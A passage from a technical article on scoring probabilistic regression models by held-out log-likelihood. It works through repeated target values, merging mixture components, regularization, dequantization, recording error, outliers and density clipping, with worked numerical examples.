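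A spike that holds 5% of a forecast's probability is correct if its value occurs 5% of the time. But the score depends far more on the spike's width than on its weight. Suppose one model gives the spike the correct weight, 0.05, and a width of 0.001, while a second gives it a weight of 0.01 and a width of one millionth. The second model understates the probability of the repeated value by a factor of five, yet it scores −0.55, which is better than the first model's −0.85. It could be 0.3 nats worse on every other row and still match the first model's score.

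Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, attribute the lack of an upper limit on the likelihood to the entropy term, which is minus infinity when one treats a target with repeated values as continuous.

Preparing the data can avoid some of this. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017), a paper on normalizing flows, describes the preparation of four public datasets. A household electricity dataset lost its reactive-power column because many entries were exactly zero. A particle-collision dataset lost five columns with too many recurring values, and a neutrino dataset lost seven. The results therefore don't show how well the models would have predicted the removed columns. Repeated values also caused difficulties in a prediction challenge held in 2005.

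Deleting only the affected rows subtly penalizes a model that accounted for the repeated value. A model that correctly gives that value 5% has 5% less for everything else, so it scores 0.05 nats lower on every remaining row than a model that ignored the value. To compare the two fairly on those rows, the analyst has to divide each model's density by the probability that model left for other values.

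Counting duplicates in the target column doesn't catch every case. If a share price often stays the same from one minute to the next, the target often equals one of the inputs, and a network can learn a spike that follows that input, even though any particular price may hardly ever repeat. Sorting the individual log scores is a more general check. With a spike one millionth wide, one row in twenty scores 9.9 and the others average −1.05, a gap that is easy to see in a histogram.

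### When components merge

The opposite fault occurs when components merge, or when all but one lose their weight, so that a density with several peaks becomes one with a single broad peak. Papers often call this mode collapse, which is confusing because Mattei and Frellsen use that name for the single-peaked models that result from a spike.

The gradient of the log score shows how merging can happen. For the mean of component $k$ it is

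$$\frac{\partial \log q(y\mid x)}{\partial \mu_k} = r_k\,\frac{y-\mu_k}{\sigma_k^2}, \qquad r_k = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(y\mid\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(y\mid\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)}$$

where $r_k$ is the component's share of the data point. A component that already fits well has a large share and takes most of the update. One with a tiny share hardly moves, even if moving it would help. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes several components converging on the same peak while the others starve and die out. In an example by Chen and colleagues, the truth is a pair of Gaussians in the plane, and a mixture trained on the NLL covers both with one component. Their alternative, which combines EM with a gradient that takes account of the geometry of the distributions, separates them.

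How much does merging cost? Let the truth be an equal mixture of $\mathcal{N}(-1, 0.5^2)$ and $\mathcal{N}(1, 0.5^2)$. The closest single Gaussian has the same mean, 0, and the same variance, $0.5^2 + 1^2 = 1.25$. Its expected NLL is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\times 1.25) = 1.53$$

The entropy of the mixture has no simple formula, but numerical integration gives 1.36 nats, so the loss is 0.17 nats. This is about a third of what a model could gain from a spike one millionth wide on 5% of the rows. If only one input in ten has two peaks, the average loss is 0.017 nats.

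That small number is fair for a user who needs only the mean and variance, because the merged Gaussian has both right. Its central 90% interval contains 95% of outcomes. But the merged Gaussian peaks at 0, where the true density has a trough, and it gives the interval from −0.25 to 0.25 a probability of 18% instead of the true 6%. A system that acts on the most likely value, such as the robot arm choosing a pose, would pick one of the worst values available.

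The loss from merging peaks grows as the peaks get narrower relative to the distance between them. When the widths are 0.05 instead of 0.5, it is 2.3 nats. Held-out likelihood therefore detects merging, and does so easily when the peaks are sharp. With 1,000 rows, even the loss of 0.17 is about ten paired standard errors. But an unrelated difference between two models, such as a spike on a repeated value, can outweigh the loss from merging.

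### Floors, ratios and penalties

The simplest protection against a collapsing component is a floor $\sigma_{\min}$ on its width, set for example by adding a constant to the network's output. No component can then have a density above $1/(\sigma_{\min}\sqrt{2\pi})$. Mattei and Frellsen give the equivalent bound for their models. With a variance floor of 1/16, the value they used on the Frey faces, the log-likelihood can't exceed 0.47 nats per dimension. They also tried training the model without a floor and stopping when its objective reached a tighter bound, computed from a finite mixture. On the Frey faces, this worked better than the floor.

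A floor rules out densities that really are narrow, and when values repeat, it largely determines the score. In the example above, two otherwise identical models with floors of 0.001 and 0.000001 would differ by 0.35 nats. A reader who didn't know about the floors would mistake this for a difference in quality.

A fixed floor also depends on the units of the target. Hathaway's 1985 constraint avoids this by setting a minimum ratio of the narrowest width to the widest, so that no component can collapse alone. Rocci and colleagues point out that there is no good general rule for choosing this minimum. A value close to 1 may exclude the correct answer, and a value close to 0 allows the spurious maxima again. Their method pulls each component's covariance towards a reference matrix and chooses the strength of the pull from the data.

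Another option is to give all components the same width, as *Component-weighted sparse group LASSO for finite mixture regression models* (2026) suggests for mixtures of regressions. The model then can't describe a sharp peak beside a broad one. Both approaches can also fail for mixture density networks, because all the widths at one training input can shrink together, keeping their ratios fixed, while the widths at other inputs stay normal.

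A penalty makes narrow widths expensive instead of impossible. The main version in *Component-weighted sparse group LASSO for finite mixture regression models* subtracts

$$\frac1n\sum_k\left(\frac{S}{\sigma_k^2} + \log\sigma_k^2\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of rows and $S$ is the variance of the middle half of the target values. As a width approaches zero, $S/\sigma_k^2$ grows faster than the likelihood does, so the penalized likelihood has an upper limit. Snoussi and Mohammad-Djafari, in *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture*, prove the same for covariance matrices with a similar penalty. They drew 100 points from ten Gaussians arranged in a circle. Plain maximum likelihood turned some of the components into needles, and the penalty prevented it.

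The penalty is weaker when values repeat. Subtracting the expression above from the summed log-likelihood stops a component with only one data point from shrinking below a width of about $\sqrt{2S/n}$, which is 4.5% of $\sqrt S$ with 1,000 rows. If the component has 50 identical points, each reduction in width raises the log-likelihood 50 times as much, so the component shrinks to 0.6% of $\sqrt S$. A penalty setting that looks safe on continuous data can therefore still allow a tall spike when values repeat.

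### Noise regularization

During training, Rothfuss and colleagues add a little fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $h$, to the inputs and targets in every batch. The model never trains on exactly the same point twice, so a spike raises the training likelihood less.

For small noise, a second-order Taylor expansion shows what this does to the training loss. Writing $h_y$ for the noise on a one-dimensional target, and leaving out a similar term for the inputs, the loss becomes approximately

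$$-\sum_i \log q(y_i\mid x_i) \;-\; \frac{h_y^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \log q(y\mid x_i)}{\partial y^2}\bigg|_{y=y_i}$$

At the centre of a Gaussian spike of width $s$, the second derivative is $-1/s^2$, so the added term is a penalty of $h_y^2/(2s^2)$. The sum of this penalty and the $\ln s$ in the loss is smallest at $s = h_y$, because the noisy copies of one value form a Gaussian of that width. Unlike the penalty above, this one stops the spike from narrowing past a width that doesn't depend on how often the value repeats. In the worked example, noise of 0.1 would reduce the spike's log density at the repeated value from 9.9 to about −1.6.

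The paper tested noise against four other ways of restraining a network, using three kinds of model (mixture density networks, normalizing flows and a mixture with fixed centres) and five real datasets. Each method's strength was chosen by cross-validation on the training set, and 20% of the rows were held out for testing. Noise had the highest held-out likelihood in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, tied in one and lost in one. For mixture density networks, noise compared as follows with weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters and was the strongest rival on most of these datasets.

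| Dataset | Noise | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Euro Stoxx 50 returns | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| New York taxi drop-offs | 5.25 | 5.07 |
| Boston housing | −2.49 | −3.29 |
| Concrete strength | −2.92 | −3.33 |
| Building energy | −1.04 | −1.21 |

The gains were largest where data were scarce. On Boston housing, with about 400 training rows, a normalizing flow scored −2.48 with noise and −14.2 with a squared penalty on its parameters. All three networks with noise also beat the classical kernel estimators there, but on building energy the best kernel estimator beat two of them.

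These results use the held-out likelihood to judge a method for improving it. The companion paper on best practices provides better evidence. Rothfuss and colleagues simulated data from known densities and measured the distance between each fit and the true density directly. Noise brought the fits closer to the true density, but the benefit shrank as the training data grew. Too much noise made the fits worse on a simulation with occasional jumps. They chose default noise levels of 0.2 for standardized inputs and 0.1 for standardized targets.

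The noise also biases the estimate towards smoothness. For the estimate to converge to what maximum likelihood would find with unlimited data, $h$ has to shrink as the number of rows $n$ grows, but more slowly than $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ counts inputs and targets together. With a fixed $h$, the scores in the paper's simulations stopped improving early. A common rule of thumb is $h = 1.06\,\hat\sigma\, n^{-1/(4+d)}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the data. For the two-peaked target above, with one input and 1,000 rows, this rule gives noise of about 0.37, which would widen each peak from 0.5 to 0.62 and raise the density in the trough from 0.11 to 0.18. For data this far from Gaussian, the paper recommends noise that shrinks faster.

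Floors, penalties and training noise constrain only the models that use them. If the test set has repeated values, a model that uses none of them can still score higher. Fixing the comparison requires changing the test data or the score.

### Adding noise to rounded targets

Rounding data produces repeated values. A pixel in an ordinary greyscale image, for example, has one of 256 brightness levels, and a model can put a spike of density on each. In *RNADE*, which presents a model that chains together mixture density networks, Uria, Murray and Larochelle (2013) call this a "cheating" solution. They prevented it by adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel in the training and test data. This practice, called dequantization, is now standard according to *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025).

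Theis and colleagues show why it works. Let $Q(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to the whole interval from $y$ to $y+1$, and let $u$ be the noise. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\log q(y+u)] \;\le\; \log\int_0^1 q(y+u)\,du = \log Q(y) \;\le\; 0$$

So the expected score on the noisy data can't exceed the log probability of the interval, which can't exceed zero. *Flow++* (2019) concludes that a model trained this way can't collapse onto the discrete values. If the rounding interval has width $\Delta$ instead of 1, the upper limit on the expected score is $-\ln\Delta$.

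Adding uniform noise to the target means that a forecast can lose points for the shape of its density inside an interval, where the data contain no information. For example, a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, centred in the correct interval, gives that interval practically all its probability, so $\log Q$ is about 0. But the noise moves the target up to five standard deviations from the centre, and the average log density is −2.8. To score well, the model has to learn a density that is flat across the interval and drops sharply at the edges, which smooth densities approximate poorly.

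One remedy is to learn the noise as well. For any noise distribution $r(u\mid y)$ on the interval,

$$\log Q(y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{u\sim r}\big[\log q(y+u) - \log r(u\mid y)\big]$$

The second term prevents a model from raising its score with a spike, because noise concentrated on the spike has a high density of its own. If $r$ has the same shape as $q$ within the interval, the two sides are equal, and the narrow Gaussian recovers its 2.8 nats. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) gives this bound for image models. In *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020), a flexible learned noise distribution consistently improved the scores. However, learning the noise requires training a second model, and the result is still only a lower bound. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* points out that diffusion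 models are trained with Gaussian noise around each discrete value but tested with uniform noise, and that this mismatch lowers the likelihood.

Dequantization suits rounded values because the rounding interval gives the noise a natural width, but an excess of exact zeros has no such interval. If 5% of the targets are zero and the analyst adds noise between 0 and 0.001, no two values are identical any more, but 5% of them still lie in an interval of width 0.001. A model that places a spike of that width there gains about 0.2 nats per test point, and over half a nat if the noise is a thousand times smaller, so the analyst's choice of noise width determines how much the zeros affect the score.

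### Scoring the rounding interval

When the model's cumulative probabilities are available, there is no need for noise. If a recorded value means that the true one lay between $a$ and $b$, the score can be the logarithm of the probability of that interval. For a mixture of Gaussians it is

$$P(a<y<b\mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-\mu_k(x)}{\sigma_k(x)}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a-\mu_k(x)}{\sigma_k(x)}\right)\right]$$

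where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A probability can't exceed 1, so the log score can't exceed 0.

Suppose the targets in the worked example were rounded to the nearest 0.01 and each model were scored on the probability it gives to the rounding interval. The interval around the repeated value contains nearly all of the spike whether the spike's width is 0.001, one millionth or one billionth. All three models therefore score −2.93 there, and narrowing the spike doesn't improve the score. The model that gave the value a weight of only 0.01 scores −4.29 there and now ranks below the correct model, by about 0.03 nats overall.

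The method requires the analyst to know how the data were rounded, which is easy for prices in cents but harder when some people report their income to the dollar and others to the nearest thousand. Halving the width of the interval lowers nearly every score by 0.69 nats, so all models must be scored on the same intervals. Some published densities are close to interval scores. The density in *AutoStan* is computed from an interval of width 0.04, so it can't exceed 25, and its log score can't exceed about 3.2.

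For exact values, such as a true zero, a better choice is a model that gives the value its own probability and uses a density for the rest. Its score is the log probability when the value occurs and the log density otherwise. This only works if all the competing models give the same values their own probabilities, because a pure density gives any exact value probability zero and scores minus infinity. Scores based on cumulative probabilities, such as the CRPS, don't have this requirement.

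### Targets on a lower-dimensional surface

When the target is a vector, the likelihood can be unbounded even if no value repeats. A component can flatten onto a plane without shrinking to a point, and its density at any data point in that plane becomes infinite as it flattens. With continuous data that fill the space, test points almost never lie in that plane. But if all the data lie on some plane or curved surface, the test points lie on it too, and a model that concentrates its density there can raise its held-out likelihood without limit.

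This happens whenever one part of the target follows from the others, as with percentages that add up to 100. Uria and colleagues found a case in earlier work on 8-by-8-pixel image patches. The researchers had subtracted each patch's average brightness, so the last pixel was always minus the sum of the other 63. In a preliminary experiment, RNADE predicted the 64th pixel with a very thin spike at its true value. A spike of width $s$ adds $-\ln s - 0.92$ to the score of every patch, which is 12.9 nats at a width of one millionth. After Uria and colleagues discarded that pixel, their best model was 0.7 nats per patch behind the best mixture of Gaussians. If they had kept it, halving the spike's width would have closed the gap.

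To see what else goes wrong, take a target in the plane that always lies on a straight line. Let $t$ be the position along the line, and suppose a model predicts $t$ with density $g(t)$ and the distance from the line with a Gaussian of width $s$. On the line, its log density is

$$\log g(t) - \ln s - 0.92$$

A poor $g$ lowers the average log-likelihood by a finite amount, say 1 nat, and making $s$ smaller by a factor of 2.7 makes up for it. A model can therefore have an enormous likelihood because it concentrates around the line, with almost any distribution along it. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) named this manifold overfitting, and its experiments include a neural density model that spiked around the correct curve but had the wrong distribution along it.

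*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) stresses that test data don't reveal the fault, because they lie on the same surface as the training data. The score grows without limit even if the density does so on only part of the surface, provided that part has positive probability and the density doesn't shrink to zero on the rest. In one dimension, a spike on 5% of the targets was likewise enough.

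If the constraint is known and linear, dropping a redundant coordinate fixes the problem, as Uria and colleagues did with the 64th pixel. In their smaller datasets, they also removed one column from every pair with a correlation above 0.98. Curved surfaces are harder, because the analyst first has to find coordinates on the surface. Adding noise in all directions makes the likelihood finite again, but the score then measures fit to the noisy data, and how much a model's score improves from finding the surface depends on the amount of noise.

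## What noisy targets and outliers do to the score

Unlike repeated values, which can raise a score without limit, noise and outliers usually lower it, and by different amounts for different models. Three problems are easy to confuse. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's noon temperature. The temperature would vary even among days with identical inputs, which is real randomness. The thermometer may read half a degree too high or too low, which is recording error. Occasionally the data also contain an outlier, a value far from all the others, because of a heatwave or a misplaced decimal point.

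### The noise floor

Suppose the target equals some function $f(x)$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. A model that knows both $f$ and $s$ still has an expected NLL of

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,s^2)$$

which is 1.42 nats when $s = 1$ and −0.88 when $s = 0.1$. This is the conditional entropy of the target, so no model can do better on average.

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, generated data with known noise and compared trained networks with the true density. With $s = 0.1$, the true density had an NLL of −0.90 on 1,000 test points (slightly below the floor, by chance) and an ensemble of five networks had −0.88. In a second dataset, the noise varied with the input, up to 0.4, and the true density had an NLL of −0.15 and the ensemble −0.11. The ensemble's NLL was 0.77 nats worse on the second dataset,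 but its distance from the true density was 0.01 nats on the first and 0.04 on the second.

Noise also makes errors cheaper. If a model predicts the right width but its mean is wrong by $d$, the average squared distance between target and mean rises from $s^2$ to $s^2 + d^2$, and the expected NLL rises by

$$\frac{d^2}{2s^2}$$

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ and the model predicts that variance correctly, an error of $d$ in the predicted mean adds $d^2/(2s^2)$ nats to the expected loss. An error of one degree therefore adds 2 nats where the noise is half a degree and 0.02 where it is five degrees. A model can reduce the larger loss by predicting a variance of $s^2 + d^2$, which accounts for its own error. The added loss is then $\tfrac12\ln(1+d^2/s^2)$, which is 0.8 nats instead of 2 in the first case and practically unchanged in the second.

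### How many test points a comparison needs

Let model A have the correct density and let model B have the same width but a mean that is wrong by $d$. If the noise in row $i$ is $e_i$, the difference between their log scores on that row is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{(e_i-d)^2 - e_i^2}{2s^2} = \frac{d^2 - 2d\,e_i}{2s^2}$$

Its mean is $d^2/(2s^2)$ and its standard deviation is $d/s$, so over $N$ rows the paired standard error is $d/(s\sqrt N)$. The expected difference equals two standard errors when

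$$\frac{d^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2d}{s\sqrt N}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N = \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

For $d/s = 0.2$ that is 400 test points, and for $d/s = 0.05$ it is 6,400. Even then, the observed difference will fall short of two standard errors in about half of test sets. Reaching that threshold with 80% probability requires about twice as many points. Without pairing, the cautious rule of non-overlapping intervals would require roughly 20,000 points to separate the two models at $d/s = 0.2$.

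Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found that all four metrics they studied stabilized beyond about 1,000 test points, and they conclude that test sets larger than that give little cause for concern. That is reasonable for estimating the score, but ranking two similar models on a noisy target can take many times more points.

### Averaging over datasets with different noise

Benchmarks often average a model's score over many datasets. The noise floors cancel when we compare models' averages only if every model has a score on every dataset. If one model crashed on the noisiest dataset and the analyst averages its remaining scores, its average looks better for that reason alone.

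Even with a complete table, quiet datasets can dominate the average score. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation 0.1 in one dataset and 1 in another. Model A's mean is off by 0.2 on the quiet dataset and correct on the noisy one, so it loses 2 nats per point on the quiet dataset. Model B's mean is correct on the quiet dataset and off by 1 on the noisy one, where it loses 0.5 nats per point. B therefore has the higher average across the two datasets, although its error is five times larger in the target's own units. The right ranking depends on whether the user cares about error relative to the noise or absolute error.

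The same question comes up within a single dataset when some rows are noisier than others. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, call a score locally scale invariant if a small error, measured as a fraction of the true distribution's width, is penalized equally at every width. The log score has this property. If a Gaussian forecast's mean is wrong by a fraction $t$ of the standard deviation, the expected score drops by $t^2/2$ nats whatever the standard deviation is. Under the CRPS, the penalty is proportional to the width. In their example, with one observation of standard deviation 0.1 and one of standard deviation 1, the average CRPS depends mostly on the second. They add that this can be desirable, for example when counties differ in population and giving every county's disease count equal weight would give people in small counties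 more influence than people in large ones.

Bolin and Wallin warn that skill scores, which divide each score by that of a reference model to make datasets comparable, are generally improper even when the original score is proper. Reporting the paired difference and its standard error for each dataset is safer. When Rothfuss and colleagues compared noise regularization with weight decay, the average gain over five datasets was 0.34 nats, and nearly half of it came from Boston housing.

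### When the recorded value is wrong

Now let the test set contain a recorded value $\tilde y$ in place of the true value $y$. If $r(\tilde y\mid y)$ is the density of the recorded value given the true one, the recorded values follow the density

$$\tilde p(\tilde y\mid x) = \int r(\tilde y\mid y)\,p(y\mid x)\,dy$$

The proof that no forecast beats the true density still holds, but with $\tilde p$ in its place. The best expected score therefore goes to a model that matches the distribution of the recorded targets, even where that differs from the true density.

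Take a true distribution $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and recording errors with variance $\omega^2$. The records follow $\mathcal N(0, 1+\omega^2)$, and a model that states the true distribution exactly loses

$$\tfrac12\big(\omega^2 - \ln(1+\omega^2)\big)$$

to the noise-widened density. This is 0.013 nats when the error variance is 0.25 and 0.15 nats when it is 1. At 0.25, every Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance between 1 and about 1.6 scores better than the truth, and at 1 the range extends to about 4.9. More test data doesn't help. With an error variance of 0.25, about 700 rows are enough to put the true density two standard errors behind the widened one, and the wrong conclusion becomes more certain as the test set grows.

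Recording error makes a correct forecast too narrow for the data it is scored on, and the log score penalizes forecasts that are too narrow more heavily than those that are too wide. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that this asymmetry extends beyond Gaussians. It holds for most, but not all, of the families they examined whose members differ only in width.

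Models trained on records with the same errors learn $\tilde p$, and their test scores make it look correct. This is a problem for someone who wants to know how hot it will actually be, but not for someone who needs to predict the record, such as a bettor whose bet depends on the official thermometer reading.

### Correcting for known errors

Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out two consequences for weather services. Proper scores can favour forecasters whose predictions of the truth are worse, and they can hide real changes in performance if the quality of observations changes over time. Ferro's solution is an error-corrected score. If $S_0(q, y)$ is the score the analyst would compute from the true value, the corrected score $S$ must satisfy

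$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(q,\tilde Y)\mid Y = y\big] = S_0(q, y)$$

for every forecast $q$ and true value $y$, so that it is right on average although the truth remains unknown. For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$ and width $\sigma$, and Gaussian errors with variance $\omega^2$, the corrected NLL is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi) + \ln\sigma + \frac{(\tilde y-\mu)^2 - \omega^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The errors inflate the squared distance by $\omega^2$ on average, and the formula subtracts it again. With an error variance of 1, this restores the correct order:

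| Forecast | Expected NLL on the records | Expected corrected NLL |
|---|---|---|
| True density, N(0, 1) | 1.92 | 1.42 |
| Noise-widened density, N(0, 2) | 1.77 | 1.52 |

The formula is simple because the log density of a Gaussian is quadratic in $y$. For a mixture, the errors change the average score by an amount that depends on the unknown true value, so subtracting a constant doesn't correct for them.

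There is an alternative that suits mixture density networks better. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), a textbook, proves that a proper score remains proper in the presence of recording error if the analyst first applies the same error to the forecast. For a mixture of Gaussians and Gaussian errors, this only means adding $\omega^2$ to the variance of each component:

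$$\tilde q(\tilde y\mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\,\mathcal N\big(\tilde y\mid \mu_k(x),\,\sigma_k(x)^2+\omega^2\big)$$

Training can use the same formula. The network maximizes the likelihood of the widened mixture, and the user removes $\omega^2$ afterwards.

However, widening shrinks the score differences between forecasts. A forecast with half the true width loses 0.81 nats when the data are exact. With an error variance of 1, widening gives that forecast a variance of 1.25 and the correct forecast a variance of 2, and the loss drops to 0.065. The widened score also depends on the amount of noise, so unlike Ferro's corrected score, it can't show whether forecasts improved over a period in which the instruments changed.

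Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, average the ideal score over the true values that could have produced the record. In the Gaussian case, this pulls each record towards the long-run mean before scoring it. Their score has the same expected value as the ideal one and a variance that is no larger. To test it, they simulated true values from $\mathcal N(0, 4)$, added errors with variances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and measured how often a significance test rejected the perfect forecast. Each test set had 1,000 points. With the ordinary log score, the test rejected the perfect forecast too often, and more often as the errors grew, because the errors shift the average score. At an error variance of 1, the mean NLL of the perfect forecast rises by $1/8$, or 0.125 nats, which is more than five times the standard error of about 0.022.

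With their own score, the test behaved almost as if the true values were known. But the method requires the distributions of both the true values and the errors, which the simulation supplied. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the distribution of true values from data. If that estimate is wrong, forecasts that share its mistakes may have an advantage. In an application to 744 hourly wind speeds from a station in Wisconsin, Bessac and Naveau took the distribution of true speeds from an earlier statistical model and the error variance, 0.25, from another study.

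### When the errors are unknown

Often the analyst knows only that the recording errors average zero. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, proved that this is enough to compare predictions of the mean by squared error or a related loss, because the errors then leave the expected difference between two forecasts unchanged. It isn't enough for predictions of the median or any other quantile. The analyst can therefore rank models by their predicted means, but has no such guarantee for the rest of the predicted distribution.

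More accurate records also make differences easier to detect. In the test-size formula above, recording error replaces $s^2$ by $s^2+\omega^2$, so errors as large as the real randomness double the number of test points needed. Hoga and Dimitriadis found the same effect in forecasts of US economic growth, which statisticians can estimate from spending, income or both. Forecasts made one quarter ahead should beat those made two or four quarters ahead, and the evidence that they did was stronger when the estimates of growth were more precise.

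Kleen (2024) proves in *Scaling and measurement error sensitivity of scoring rules for distribution forecasts* that rankings by the CRPS are less sensitive to gross measurement error than rankings by the log score. The paper supports the result with simulations modelled on US growth figures and stock-market volatility, and with forecasts of the volatility of S&P 100 shares. A likely reason is that the penalty for a distant value grows with the square of the distance under a Gaussian log score, but only in proportion to the distance under the CRPS.

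A recent dispute over weather models shows how much the choice of temperature data can matter. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble on heat records in 2022. It uses two gridded estimates of the actual temperatures, the centre's operational analysis and an older reconstruction called ERA5. The operational analysis contains 795,818 record-breaking cases and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. Ensemble forecasts consist of separate simulations and have no density, so the paper uses the Brier score, the squared difference between an event's predicted probability and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't).

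Both AI models clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against the operational analysis, on which developers had tuned them. The physics-based ensemble did better on records three days ahead when scored against ERA5. An AI model trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020 data. Each model had learned the peculiarities of its training data, as expected from the mathematics. The AI models also did better against readings from 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% half a day later.

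Wessel and colleagues also applied a version of Ferro's correction. They treated each dataset in turn as the truth and estimated how often the other missed a real event or contained a false one. The AI models had the best corrected scores whichever dataset was treated as the truth. The corrected score is no longer proper, however, and it becomes unreliable when the two datasets agree little more than they would by chance. It also can't detect errors that both datasets share, so the station readings are stronger evidence.

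### How one outlier can decide a comparison

A target that lies 10 standard deviations from the centre of a Gaussian forecast adds $10^2/2 = 50$ nats to the NLL. In a test set of 1,000 points, that one target lowers the mean held-out log-likelihood by 0.05 nats, about twice the gap between the two methods in *AutoStan*.

Outliers raise the NLL far less for forecasts with heavier tails. The table gives the NLL at three outcomes for a standard Gaussian, for a mixture with 99% of its weight on that Gaussian and 1% on a Gaussian of width 10, and for a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a bell curve whose tails fall off as a power of the distance from the center.

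| Forecast | NLL at 0 | NLL at 10 | NLL at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.92 | 50.9 | 5,001 |
| Gaussian with a 1% wide component | 0.93 | 8.3 | 57.8 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.97 | 10.1 | 23.8 |

Suppose 999 test points come from the standard Gaussian and one lies at 10. Compared with a standard Gaussian forecast, the mixture loses less than 0.01 nats per point on the ordinary points and gains 42.6 nats on the outlier, which adds 0.043 nats to its average over all 1,000 points. The mixture's average score is therefore more than 0.03 nats higher, even though the Gaussian forecast is exactly right for 999 of the points.

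The paired standard error gives some protection against leads that come from a single row. One very large difference raises the average and the standard error by almost the same amount, so such a lead is never much more than one standard error. Recomputing the average difference without its largest term is a quick check.

If values like the outlier really occur about once in 1,000 cases, the mixture is the better description and should score higher. If someone typed 100 instead of 10, the mixture's higher score comes from predicting typing errors. The score is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to check where the value came from.

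A model that is confidently wrong can incur an enormous penalty even on ordinary targets. This happened when Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues trained two networks on data with a gap in the inputs and then tested them on the whole range. The networks had NLLs of 36.4 and 31.2, compared with −1.6 for the true density. If the rows in the gap, about 30% of the test set, account for all the excess, the first network lost an average of about 127 nats on each, as if the targets lay about 16 predicted standard deviations from the centre. The first network had the worse NLL but the lower calibration error.

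### Infinite scores

Uniform forecasts and histograms with empty bins can score minus infinity because they give some values zero density. A Gaussian density is never zero, but in double-precision arithmetic it rounds to zero at about 39 standard deviations from the mean, so software that computes the density and then takes its logarithm can also return minus infinity. Computing the log density directly avoids this.

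Heavy tails in the target can make a Gaussian forecast's expected NLL infinite even though every individual score is finite. To see what then happens on a test set, let the probability of a value beyond $y$ shrink like $y^{-\nu}$. The largest of $N$ values then grows like $N^{1/\nu}$, and its contribution to the average NLL grows like

$$\frac{(N^{1/\nu})^2}{N} = N^{2/\nu-1}$$

For $\nu = 1.5$, the typical largest contribution to the average grows as $N^{1/3}$, so it is ten times as big in a test set 1,000 times larger, and the average does not converge. For $\nu$ between 2 and 4 the average converges, but the individual scores have infinite variance, so the usual standard errors are meaningless.

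### Why clipping makes the score improper

The obvious remedy is to put a floor under the density. The analyst chooses a small number $\varepsilon$ and uses

$$\log\max\big(q(y\mid x),\,\varepsilon\big)$$

so that no outcome can cost more than $-\log\varepsilon$. But a forecaster then has nothing to lose by cutting the density to zero wherever it is already below $\varepsilon$, and can use the freed probability elsewhere.

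To see how much this gains, let $t$ be the true probability of landing where the true density $p$ is below $\varepsilon$. A forecaster who reports $p$ scores $\log\varepsilon$ there and $\log p$ everywhere else. A forecaster who sets the density to zero in that region and divides the rest by $1-t$ still scores $\log\varepsilon$ there, but gains $-\ln(1-t)$ on all other outcomes. The expected gain is

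$$-(1-t)\ln(1-t)$$

which is positive whenever $t$ lies between 0 and 1. The truth no longer has the best expected score, so the clipped score is improper.

For a standard Gaussian and a density floor of 0.1, the dishonest forecast gains 0.09 nats by assigning zero density to everything beyond 1.7 standard deviations, where 10% of outcomes fall. The gain drops to 0.007 nats with a floor of 0.01, and to about 0.00002 nats with a floor at a log density of −10. A very low floor is therefore nearly harmless for targets like this, but each outlier can still take 10 nats off the total score. The floor also depends on the target's units, so changing the units without changing the floor may change the ranking.

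Leaving out each model's worst rows has the same fault, because a model can then assign very low density to a few outcomes without hurting its score. It is safer to remove physically impossible values, using a rule fixed in advance and applied to all models. Each density may then need rescaling, as with deleted repeated values.

Keeping only the extreme rows also distorts the score. Wessel and colleagues note that judging forecasts only on observed heat records favours forecasts that predict temperatures that are too high. They avoid this by fixing the temperature thresholds beforehand and scoring the forecast for every day, whether or not that day broke a record.

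Two other approaches avoid the incentive that clipping creates. The modeller can build the protection into the forecast, for example with the 1% wide component above, and have the whole density scored unchanged. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (Gressmann, Király and colleagues, 2019) lists outlier capping for the log score among its meta-algorithms, which are procedures wrapped around a prediction method. Alternatively, the analyst can switch to a proper score that limits the influence of any one outcome, such as the density power divergence.

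### When a heavy penalty is right

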